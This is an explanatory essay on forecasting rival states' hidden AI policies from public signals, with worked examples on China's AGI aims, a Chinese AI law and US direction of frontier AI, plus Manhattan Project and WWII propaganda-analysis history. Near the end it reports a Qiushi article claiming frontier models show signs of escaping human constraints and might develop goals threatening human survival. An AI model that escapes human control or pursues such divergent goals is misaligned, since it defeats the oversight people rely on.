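# Predicting Rival States' Undisclosed AI Policies from Public Signals

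## What is being predicted, from what, and by whom

Governments do not disclose many of their decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Rival governments want to know these decisions because the decisions affect budgets, export controls, military plans and whether an agreement is worth signing. Officials and outside analysts therefore estimate them from what they can see, such as official texts, purchases, data centres, released models and the conduct of officials. American study of China is the best documented case. Chinese analysts study the United States in much the same way.

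An undisclosed AI policy is a government's decision, plan or standing rule about AI that it has not made public or has described misleadingly. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), provide an example. Official documents direct the PLA towards "intelligentization", roughly the spread of AI through its equipment, staff work and training. Yet *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reports that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on how exactly AI fits into them. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such guidance exists in secret or the matter is still undecided.

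### Capability, policy, deployment, intention

Capability is what a state can do. In 2025 researchers from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing, published a paper describing how they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run on military networks. Reuters reported on the paper in a story carried by The Citizen, *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, and identified about two dozen other military-linked cases. The paper is decent evidence that PLA researchers can do this, but much weaker evidence that anyone above them ordered it.

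Policy is what the leadership has ordered, permitted or forbidden. Purchase notices are relatively close to policy, since somebody has to approve a tender. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and inferred the PLA's priorities for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. A request shows what the PLA wants to buy, which may differ from what it ends up owning.

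Deployment is what a state has fielded. Reuters reviewed PLA research papers, tenders and patents for a report in the Taipei Times (2025), but could not confirm that all the products existed, and it cautioned that a patent does not necessarily mean a working system exists. It also could not tell whether the Nvidia chips in the documents had reached China before or after American export controls.

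Intention, finally, is what a state would do in a crisis. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the American and Chinese governments declared that humans should retain control of nuclear weapons. This is declared policy, but whether either leadership would keep to it with minutes to decide is a question of intention, and the leaders themselves may not know the answer. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a harder case, in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They worry that this arrangement stays stable only if each side can see clearly into the other's projects. A government in this position has to estimate both how far a rival's project has got and what the rival would do if attacked.

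Analysts make mistakes when they treat evidence of one of these as evidence of another. Another CSET study, of what Chinese officers and defence engineers write, calls high-level strategic plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice", which is a warning against inferring deployment from policy. Capability is no more reliable a guide to deployment. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study for the European research group Defense AI Observatory, describes a well-resourced Chinese system for developing AI but reports that most observers judged the PLA to be far from any revolutionary use of it.

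### Public signals and secret collection

A public signal is anything an outsider can lawfully observe that bears on an undisclosed policy, whether or not the state meant to show it. A speech and a new power line to a data centre both count. Open-source intelligence is intelligence that analysts draw from publicly available material, though the finished product may well be secret.

National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, for checking whether another state is keeping an agreement. The distinction between these and open sources is less clear now that companies sell satellite data to anyone who pays. In *Private Eyes*, Haver (2023) found from Chinese procurement records that the PLA is one of the buyers. Interception is still left to governments, so a think tank can count the buildings on a site but can't listen to calls about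 plans to build more.

Access to open material is also unequal. Haver argues that Western openness lets the PLA collect material freely, while Western militaries face a closed system. But a PLA media official warned in 2020 that foreign agencies were piecing together military secrets from Chinese press reports, and listed careless habits such as printing unprocessed pictures of equipment. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, blames much of the imbalance on the PLA's restrictions on its doctrinal texts, but also calls on the US government to reopen its translation service, the Open Source Enterprise, to the public. *Artificial Eyes*, published by the security company Recorded Future, warns of a newer risk, that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to feed Western analysts convincing false material.

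### From a signal to a probability

How much should one signal change an analyst's mind? The usual starting point is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in comparable cases. Bayes' rule then says how to revise it. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst suspects a government of secretly putting its AI laboratories under military direction, and that the base rate is one in ten comparable governments. The laboratories then stop publishing papers, which the analyst judges three times as probable under military direction as without it. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. The suspicion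 is still more likely wrong than right, though someone who forgot the base rate might have treated the silence as near proof.

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a forecast, however striking it looks. In September 2026, Americans were arguing over whether to slow AI development. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed remarks by Chinese experts who held that the "slow down" and "not stop" camps shared the aim of containing China. The experts may be right about the aim, but if a call to slow down and a call to press on count equally as signs of containment, neither is evidence for it. An American analyst makes the same mistake by reading a Chinese safety proposal as a trick and the absence of one as recklessness.

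### Who does the estimating

In the United States, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department make estimates for the government, mostly in secret. Open-source work supports, or "enables", their classified reporting, in the words of a CSET study of how the two countries monitor foreign science. Think tanks publish their estimates. At RAND, for instance, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements, to work out how the PLA sees its own AI plans. Security companies and news agencies do similar work, and forecasting groups ask panels of people for numerical probabilities.

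China puts open sources first. CSET traces the Chinese system for monitoring foreign science and technology to statutes from 1958 and estimates its staff at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. Much of their work is finding foreign technology and transferring it to China, so only some of it can concern foreign governments' plans. Language may also contribute to the preference for open sources, since the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence".

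Haver's records cover 50 projects between January 2019 and January 2023 in which the PLA or the defence industry sought open-source intelligence. The buyers included the Joint Staff Department, the army, navy and air force, and the Academy of Military Science. The subjects included other countries' doctrine, decision-making and AI research. In a 2020 tender, a body linked to the Academy asked for web crawlers and machine translation to replace staff who were browsing foreign sites and pasting text by hand.

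Direct evidence also shows that Chinese specialists read American AI policy. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of them mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. When the White House published two AI strategy papers in 2016, many Chinese strategists took them as signals that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy. China's State Council issued its own national AI plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American papers. The articles were all openly available and do not state the PLA's official position, but they show Chinese readers inferring intent from published strategies. CSET warns Americans against relying on this kind of document when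 they read China.

Chinese commentary on current American policy is easier to find but harder to use. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who conclude from the public debate that anxiety about China is distorting Washington's priorities. The Global Times writes to persuade, so the views of the experts it cites are a poor guide to what Chinese officials privately believe.

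### The race against a German bomb

According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs "firmly believed" for most of the Second World War that they were racing Germany. They believed this because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and German armies had since captured uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy-water plant in Norway.

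In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence on German work. He assumed that German scientists were as able and well informed as American ones. This was a reasonable guess about capability, and Compton turned it into a guess about policy by supposing that Berlin would decide as Washington had. Intelligence analysts call this mirror-imaging. The memo also suited Compton because he wanted to speed up the American programme.

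That same month Germany cut its project back. "No orders were given to build atomic bombs," the physicist Werner Heisenberg recalled in a memoir that the Nuclear Museum quotes. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) go further in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, arguing that Germany never started a bomb programme and so can't be said to have failed at one. They put German nuclear spending at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project. They estimate that spending 2 billion marks would have strained the German economy about as much as 2 billion dollars strained the American one, which makes the German effort roughly 200 times smaller. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb but might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined project by about mid-1940. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about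 the scientists, who he thinks worked as hard as they could with what they had. Neither side thinks the German state ever attempted the industrial effort that a bomb required.

Some of this was visible in the open literature. German journals carried about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, went through them for the first few years, saw no sign of a crash programme and later wrote, "On the whole, my findings were reassuring." Robert Oppenheimer was warier. In March 1944 he examined a German paper that seemed to show ignorance on a decisive point, and noted that the ignorance might be "deliberate" or "feigned". Popp and colleagues doubt that the Americans ever studied the German journals systematically. The papers are easier to interpret in hindsight, but they deserved some weight,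 since American physicists had stopped publishing their own results.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Its officers found Heisenberg's movements too easy to follow, and they saw no attempt at industrial production. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was indeed unlikely, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He had some grounds for this, since even a small chance of a German bomb could justify a great deal of precaution. But failing to separate the likelihood of a bomb from the consequences of being wrong makes it hard for any evidence to change the plan. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

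Proof that Germany had no bomb did not come until November 1944, when a US scientific intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed it. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, who years later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence". At the time, according to Wellerstein, Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945. By then a project that had begun as a deterrent against Germany was preparing a weapon for use against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it turned out that there was no race with Germany.

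The same intelligence services soon made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet progress. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years before American experts expected it, according to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation on scientific intelligence.

### How often this happens with AI

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies the German case to AI. A government that wrongly believes it is in a close race may accept dangers it would otherwise refuse, much as the Manhattan Project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes separating the people who assess a rival's progress from those building the American system, because the builders would gain from exaggerating that progress.

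Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that Western observers have overestimated China. Its R1 model set off a panic and a fall in US technology shares in January 2025, but later analysis suggested that anyone extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. This is only one episode, and it involved investors rather than intelligence analysts. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* offers a second hint of overestimation. While American headlines announced that China had won the AI race, Chinese military authors were writing about how to catch up. But those authors could also misjudge the gap, and some, like Compton, had programmes to promote.

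Neither work gives an error rate, and there seems to be no public tally from which to calculate one. That would require a set of dated estimates about rivals' AI programmes, including the unremarkable ones that proved correct, and a reliable account of what was true in each case. Governments classify the estimates, and the rival may never reveal the truth. False alarms also attract more attention than sound judgments, so a list of famous mistakes would make the record look worse than it is. Nobody can therefore say whether exaggeration is the more common error about AI. An analyst who discounted every report of Chinese progress to avoid repeating the German mistake would risk underestimating China, as in the Soviet case.

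## Writing a question whose answer can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Whether China's leadership is trying to build it matters a lot in Washington, where the idea of a race with China has become an argument for building faster. Specialists on China disagree about the answer, though they mostly read the same official documents.

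### One set of documents, several readings

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that China's government is trying to build general AI. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes one state strategy with two tracks. Wide deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research is meant to give China general AI under its own control. Johnson cites a series of official texts and decisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, included general AI models and theory in its national plan of 2017. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, to "win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI+"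 plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Much of this is inference, at least about the central leadership. Johnson writes that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". The passages Johnson quotes from the AI+ plan concern agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies. The explicit references to AGI come mostly from cities, provinces and research institutes.

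In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan treats the same AI+ plan as a way to spread AI applications through the economy. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* supports that reading. It reports that most delegates at the annual political meetings in March 2025 regarded AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI moonshot the year before.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* gives the fullest version of the applications case, as a debate the newsletter staged in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points out that the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023. The sceptic replies that the phrase can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", and that the Party's newspaper soon explained that it meant the latter. The industry ministry then listed "AGI" in a funding round, but the projects called for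 data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors, a tiny number by American standards. ChinaTalk judges the sceptic the winner but warns that things could change.

They did change somewhat. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways toward" AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that the planners listed general-purpose large models separately, which makes the mundane translation hard to defend. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where being AGI-pilled means believing that AGI is probably only years away and worth enormous investment. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) also found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

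A phrase in a Five-Year Plan carries more weight than one in a speech because, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*, the plan binds government bodies and guides central funding. Still, an instruction to "explore" sets no budget or deadline. The public record supports Johnson's claim that the Chinese state backs AGI research alongside deployment. It gives much less support to the idea that the leadership has put AGI ahead of its other aims for AI.

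### Disagreements about facts and about words

Johnson and ChinaTalk reach different conclusions from similar findings. ChinaTalk finds no moonshot project and counts that as evidence that China is not racing. Johnson also denies that the effort is a "quixotic moonshot" and thinks it runs through ordinary industrial planning. They disagree about whether steady support without a crash programme counts as "trying", and no further document from Beijing will settle that. CSET researchers find that China leads in spreading AI and that the state sponsors several routes to AGI, so they could side with either, depending on the verb used in the question.

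The term "AGI" causes a similar problem. Qian reports that many prominent Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to require a body, with the machine learning by acting in the physical world. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. A leader who endorsed AGI in Zheng's sense might have meant robots. The Chinese company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would see this as a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax barely described it that way.

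Other disagreements are factual. In ChinaTalk's debate, both sides accept that no Chinese organisation had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The believer blames American export controls. The sceptic answers that China added about a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them thinly, because no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them in one place. If chips became plentiful, only the believer would expect giant clusters.

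Two analysts can quickly separate a disagreement about words from a disagreement about what Beijing will do by avoiding the disputed words. If they can't use "AGI" or "trying" and have to say what they expect Beijing to fund, order or build, some of their disagreement will disappear, and whatever remains is worth forecasting.

### The procedure

A checkable question specifies an actor, an act, a threshold, a date and the source that will settle it. "China" is too vague an actor, because the measures Beijing's city government issued in 2023 are only indirect evidence about the Politburo. The act has to be something an outsider could observe, such as publishing a text or announcing a budget. The threshold stops a trivial instance from counting, and the date stops a forecaster from claiming indefinitely that the event is still to come. The source matters most when the evidence is messy, so the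 analyst should also decide in advance how to settle the question if the source publishes nothing.

Next come the rival hypotheses. For AGI there are at least four:

1. The leadership has ordered a programme to reach human-level AI and gives it priority.
2. The leadership backs AGI research as one bet among many and cares more about deployment.
3. The leadership wants useful general-purpose AI and has borrowed the talk of AGI from its scientific advisers.
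4. No single policy exists. Ministries, cities, laboratories and companies pursue different aims under the same slogans.

Analysts easily forget the fourth, because asking "what is China's policy?" presupposes that there is one. Yet Qian describes state-backed laboratories interpreting AI+ creatively to justify AGI research. AI+ became part of central policy only after almost a decade of local experiments, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*.

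The analyst then splits the hidden question into parts. The thresholds below are judgement calls. The threshold of 20 billion yuan, for instance, is roughly ten times the $300 million that ChinaTalk gives for an earlier Chinese AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

| Hidden part | Checkable version, by 31 December 2027 | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AGI an official goal? | Will the State Council or the Party's Central Committee publish a dated target for AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks? | The official text |
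| Is the centre paying for it? | Will a central body announce a single AGI programme worth at least 20 billion yuan? | A ministry notice or budget |
| Is the centre concentrating computing power? | Will a central body assign 100,000 or more AI chips at one site to one developer? | An official announcement, or two independent outside estimates |
| Do the leaders think AGI is near? | None | Possibly archives, decades later |

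The question in the last row may never be settled. A run of "no" answers cannot rule out a secret programme, just as the Allies could not be sure about a German bomb until they had captured the papers. Before using any of these questions, it helps to invent a few outcomes that would be hard to score and ask two colleagues how they would score each. If they disagree, the question needs clearer wording.

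### How Chinese AI rules get made

Predicting whether China will publish a draft AI law, the first worked example, requires some knowledge of how China makes rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a funnel with four layers. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology define what sort of problem it is. Third, scholars, companies and journalists argue over solutions. Fourth, the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Ideas also travel back up the funnel. For AI, most of the activity has taken place in the last two layers, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafting the rules.

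The expert debate is a useful guide to what a rule will contain. Tencent, a technology company, popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a gentler name for deepfakes, and the CAC put it in the title of a regulation. Reporting and research on delivery drivers' working conditions led to protections for drivers in the rules on recommendation algorithms. When the CAC proposed very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars published suggested changes and companies lobbied quietly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC adopted many of the suggestions in the final version in July.

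Timing is harder to predict before a draft appears. The CAC took four months to finalise its draft on recommendation algorithms, ten months for deep synthesis and three for generative AI. Forecasters can therefore expect a final rule within about a year of a CAC draft, though this rests on only three cases. The wait before a draft varies far more. The Party's alarm about recommendation algorithms began in 2017, but the draft came in August 2021, while the generative AI draft came less than five months after ChatGPT's release. These intervals are a less reliable guide to a national law, which has to pass through the State Council and the legislature.

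### Will China publish a draft AI law?

On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. The official gave no date, and China still had no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. A checkable question would be:

> By 31 December 2027, will the National People's Congress, the State Council or the Ministry of Justice publish for public comment the full text of a draft national law that governs AI in general?

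The wording excludes drafts by academics, such as the one from Zhejiang University in October 2026, and new AI clauses in older laws, like those already in the Cybersecurity Law. It also excludes cabinet regulations, which is easier to miss because the Chinese word for legislation, *lifa*, can cover them as well as laws. Beijing could keep its November promise by issuing a regulation, and the answer would still be "no". An analyst who cares about any comprehensive rule would need a second question.

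The source that will settle the question is easy to monitor. The legislature had released draft laws for comment 30 times in 2026 by 9 September, according to the Workers' Daily (工人日报) report *制定托育服务法等已推进或列入今年立法工作计划* (2026).

For a base rate, the closest cases are earlier promises about the same law. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both proposed to submit a draft to the legislature. The law then took a back seat to economic problems, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance*, recount. That makes no successes in two attempts. A standard correction for tiny samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts:

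(0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

This is crude, but better than concluding from two failures that the event is impossible.

The November promise should change the estimate very little. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that the planning agency had already promised on 31 July to speed up the AI Law. Much of the November wording also repeats the State Council's legislative plan of 11 May. Officials would probably have repeated that wording whether a draft was finished, the ministries were still arguing, or no agreed policy existed and each agency was quoting the plan.

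The legislature's own plan is more informative. It lists AI only among the preparatory items, for review "as circumstances allow". In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily (法治日报), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng says China's path is to make rules for particular fields first and a unified law once conditions are ripe, and wants present work to stay within the existing framework of specialised rules. However, within one year a cabinet plan, a justice minister and the planning agency all called for faster work, which suggests more than routine interest.

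The Carnegie Endowment finds that Beijing has tended to tighten control when it felt technologically confident and the economy was strong, and to loosen it when confidence and the economy were both weak. In 2025 confidence was high but the economy was weak, so the pattern gave no clear forecast.

A probability of about 30% seems reasonable. The next important evidence is the legislature's 2027 plan, which should appear in the spring if it follows the 2026 timetable. The 2026 plan listed 19 bills for a first review, according to GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan* (2026). If the 2027 plan lists an AI bill for a first review, the probability should rise well above half.

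### Will Washington direct frontier AI?

An analyst in Beijing might ask whether the United States will place frontier AI development under government direction. "Direction" is vague, as "trying" was in the Chinese case. The US government already buys AI services, grants regulatory exemptions and restricts companies on national security grounds, all of which could count as direction. Yet Jernite and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, conclude that American industrial strategy still operates through large private companies "in interdependence with the state rather than at its direction".

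The threshold has to separate directing from buying and from forbidding. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without deciding which aircraft Boeing designs. One version is:

> By 19 January 2029, will the US federal government have used a statute, an executive order or an ownership stake to decide what a leading American AI developer trains, or to take over management of its training?

The date is the last full day of the current presidential term, so the question doesn't mix two administrations. A "leading" company could be any with one of the three highest-ranked American models on a named public index when the government acts. Contracts that a company signs freely don't count. The sources for settling the question are the Federal Register (for executive orders and regulations), statutes, court records and companies' securities filings.

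The hypotheses resemble those on the Chinese list. Washington may be moving towards control, or it may prefer to influence companies that keep making the decisions. The companies may be steering the government. Or there may be no single policy, with one department promoting a company's products while another restricts them. Jernite and colleagues mention contract disputes and national security designations that affected Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. These are little evidence of whether Washington is moving towards control, because a government that only wanted better terms from its suppliers might do the same. A Chinese reader could still easily take them as the first steps towards a takeover.

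The base rate is low and badly defined. The obvious precedents, federal control of the railways from 1917 and the Manhattan Project, come from world wars. A probability below 10% looks right for this version. The probability that the government will gain a legal power to stop a training run should be higher, and it can't be lower if managing the training includes that power.

Secrecy limits what either answer means. If the government gave a laboratory a classified order, the question would still resolve "no", even though that is exactly what Beijing wanted to know about. A "no" would mean only that nobody had publicly documented government direction by January 2029.

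### The cost of precision

Vague forecasts can't be proved wrong, and many intelligence forecasts are too vague to score. But a precise question may miss what matters, because the parts an analyst can check may not be the important ones. Counting references to AGI in Chinese policy is easy, but it would have missed MiniMax's automated coding. A draft AI law could appear on schedule and contain little that anyone can enforce. The Carnegie Endowment makes this complaint about an existing rule requiring platforms to "actively transmit positive energy".

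As a safeguard, an analyst can write down, before the answer arrives, how much it would change the broader judgement. Suppose the analyst gives a 20% chance to the first hypothesis above, a priority programme for human-level AI, and thinks an official AGI target by the end of 2027 is 40% likely if the programme exists and 10% likely if it doesn't. A "yes" multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, raising the probability to 50%. A "no" multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, lowering the probability to about 14%. With these invented inputs, the question is worth asking.

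The question about the draft AI law fails the same test. Beijing might well publish a draft with or without a secret AGI programme, so if the analyst thinks publication is equally likely in both cases, either answer leaves the estimate at 20%. The question is still useful to a company that has to comply with Chinese law.

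## Reading official statements and party journals

Official texts are usually the easiest evidence to obtain about an undisclosed policy, but their writers are trying to influence readers, sometimes including the analyst. The best-documented test of whether outsiders can still learn from such texts comes from the Second World War. A unit of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, followed German radio and newspapers and tried to infer what the Nazi leadership was planning. After the war, Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, checked the unit's inferences against captured German records.

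### From words to plans

The simplest method is to look for a pattern in a state's propaganda that regularly precedes a particular action. German propagandists campaigned against some countries before the Nazis invaded them, and one of the propagandists, Hans Fritzsche, later described this in an affidavit for the Nuremberg Tribunal. If they always did so, a new campaign against a neighbour would give warning of an attack. But George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, notes that even early writers on the subject came to doubt that a single regular pattern would be enough for prediction.

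The alternative was an indirect method. The analyst first works out the propaganda strategy, meaning what the propagandist wants an audience to believe or expect, and then asks what plan or private expectation among the leaders would make that strategy sensible. To answer, the analyst imagines the leaders planning something else and considers whether the propaganda would have looked different. If not, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

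One of George's cases concerns Japan's threats in the spring of 1943 to execute captured Allied airmen who had bombed its territory. German newspapers reported the threats but did not suggest that Germany would do the same. This made sense if Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted to avoid raising an expectation that the leadership had no plan to meet. His diary for 10 May supports this reading. He wrote that the Führer "has no intention of following the Japanese procedure," and he resolved to keep the press from suggesting otherwise.

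The question of whether Germany would launch a summer offensive in Russia mattered more. In late May 1943 General Eisenhower's chief of staff returned from Washington with the assessment that Germany was about to attack on a "monstrous" scale. Hitler's order of 13 March had called only for taking the initiative in certain sectors, and Goebbels mentioned a "limited offensive" towards Kursk in his diary entry for 7 May. Germany attacked there on 5 July. The battle was enormous, but George judges the plan behind it to have been far smaller than those of the two previous summers. He uses the case to show that analysing propaganda could help answer a question that other Allied intelligence got wrong.

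George also considered which actions a government prepares its public for. Officials have a reason to start explaining early if they plan a shocking declaration of war, the trial of prominent leaders or the use of a weapon that people find immoral, but not if they expect a victory or plan a bigger food ration. Leaders who doubt that an offensive will succeed also have a reason not to raise hopes. Similarly, a government about to restrain a popular AI industry would probably want to prepare public opinion first, but a secret AI research programme needs no such preparation, so newspapers are a poor place to look for one.

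### The V-weapons and North Africa

British analysts made the most admired inference described in Alexander George's 1959 book on propaganda analysis. The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, calls their analysis "brilliant" and adds that the FCC's analysts did less well on the same problem.

In 1943 German propaganda promised retaliation for the bombing of German cities. British analysts assumed that Goebbels would not deliberately mislead his own public about an increase in German power, and concluded that a new weapon existed. They also thought he would avoid promising retaliation too long before he could deliver it, presumably because a public kept waiting would stop believing him. They allowed him three months at most, so they could use a promise to estimate the latest date by which German leaders expected to strike.

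This was an estimate of what the leaders expected, and they could be wrong. According to Goebbels's diary for 10 September 1943, Hitler told him that British air raids had set the preparations back by four to eight weeks. The first V-1 flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944. The weapons were so slow to arrive that some senior Allied officers suspected the launching sites in northern France were a hoax. The propaganda was a reason to doubt that the sites were a hoax, even though nobody could reliably predict the date of the attack from it.

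American analysts at the FCC failed on North Africa because they were focused on the wrong region. Before the Allied landings there in November 1942, the British told their analysts to look for signs of German concern about North Africa. Nobody briefed the FCC's analysts in this way, so they kept looking for German views about an Allied landing across the English Channel or elsewhere in northern Europe. An analyst today who reads Chinese texts only for signs of a race to AGI could similarly miss a change in domestic controls.

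George scored the FCC inferences that the records could confirm or refute, and cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis can be an objective way to answer certain kinds of question. His score does not measure the method's general accuracy, because he chose the cases in his article where some verification was possible, and the evidence was uneven even for those. In 1942, for example, German broadcasts to Brazil changed in tone and content some time before submarines torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August. Hitler had authorised the attacks, but George found no direct proof that the broadcasters and the navy had coordinated.

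The diary is also an incomplete record to check predictions against. Doob's *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda* describes a manuscript of close to 6,800 pages that covers January 1942 to December 1943 "with many gaps". The manuscript ends six months before the first V-1 attack. Few analysts of today's AI policies can expect to get a record even this complete.

### Five rules for Chinese texts

George valued comparisons between what a government told different audiences, and attention to slight changes in wording. Analysts of China work in much the same way. Their rules of thumb can be put briefly:

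1. Rank the outlet. A decision of the Party's Central Committee or the State Council carries more weight than an article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, or the People's Daily, its newspaper. Those two usually carry more weight than the Global Times or a commercial website.
2. Identify the author and the author's office. A minister writing about the ministry's own work may be announcing policy. A professor may be trying to change it.
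3. Track set phrases. Chinese officials repeat approved wording, called *tifa*, so a new phrase or the disappearance of an old one can reflect a decision.
4. Compare versions for Chinese and foreign readers. A promise that appears only in English commits officials at home to less.
5. Notice silence, but only where a text of that kind would normally mention the subject.

None of these rules works alone. A senior outlet can publish an obscure author, and an editor can change a phrase for reasons of style. The third rule also requires a lot of careful counting. George criticised the FCC for neglecting systematic quantitative methods. Software that tracks the wording of the People's Daily now does part of that counting.

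### A warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI rapidly improving AI, systems might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese regulation, regards this as the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

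The outlet ranks high, but the author's rank is unknown. Qing Yuan has no stated office, and the name could belong to an individual or a writing group, since Party publications often use pen names for collective work.

Chinese writers have not settled on a term for an intelligence explosion. Qing Yuan uses *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst". A column that Yu Huashen (余华莘) published on Sina Finance in August 2026 uses *zhineng baozha*, literally "intelligence explosion", for the stage at which automated researchers compress ten years of progress into one or less. Beijing probably hasn't approved a set phrase for the idea, since writers would then likely have converged on it. In Qiushi, the surrounding sentence about goals and human survival makes "intelligence explosion" the more likely meaning of *zhineng baofa*, but the term alone doesn't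 prove it.

In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) told English-speaking readers that it was better "to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. Qing Yuan, writing for Party readers, makes no such appeal and asks governments to leave reasonable room for industrial experiments and to release AI's full value to the economy. This contrast is only limited evidence that Beijing recommends slowness mainly to foreigners, because different people wrote the two articles nine months apart and neither is a translation of the other. Comparing the Chinese and English versions of the same official speech would be a much better test.

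The rule about silence is the most useful of the five here. Qing Yuan quotes Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July, including a call to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable". None of the quoted phrases mentions extinction. A writer with a statement from Xi about human survival would have had every reason to quote it, so this essay doesn't show Xi endorsing the warning.

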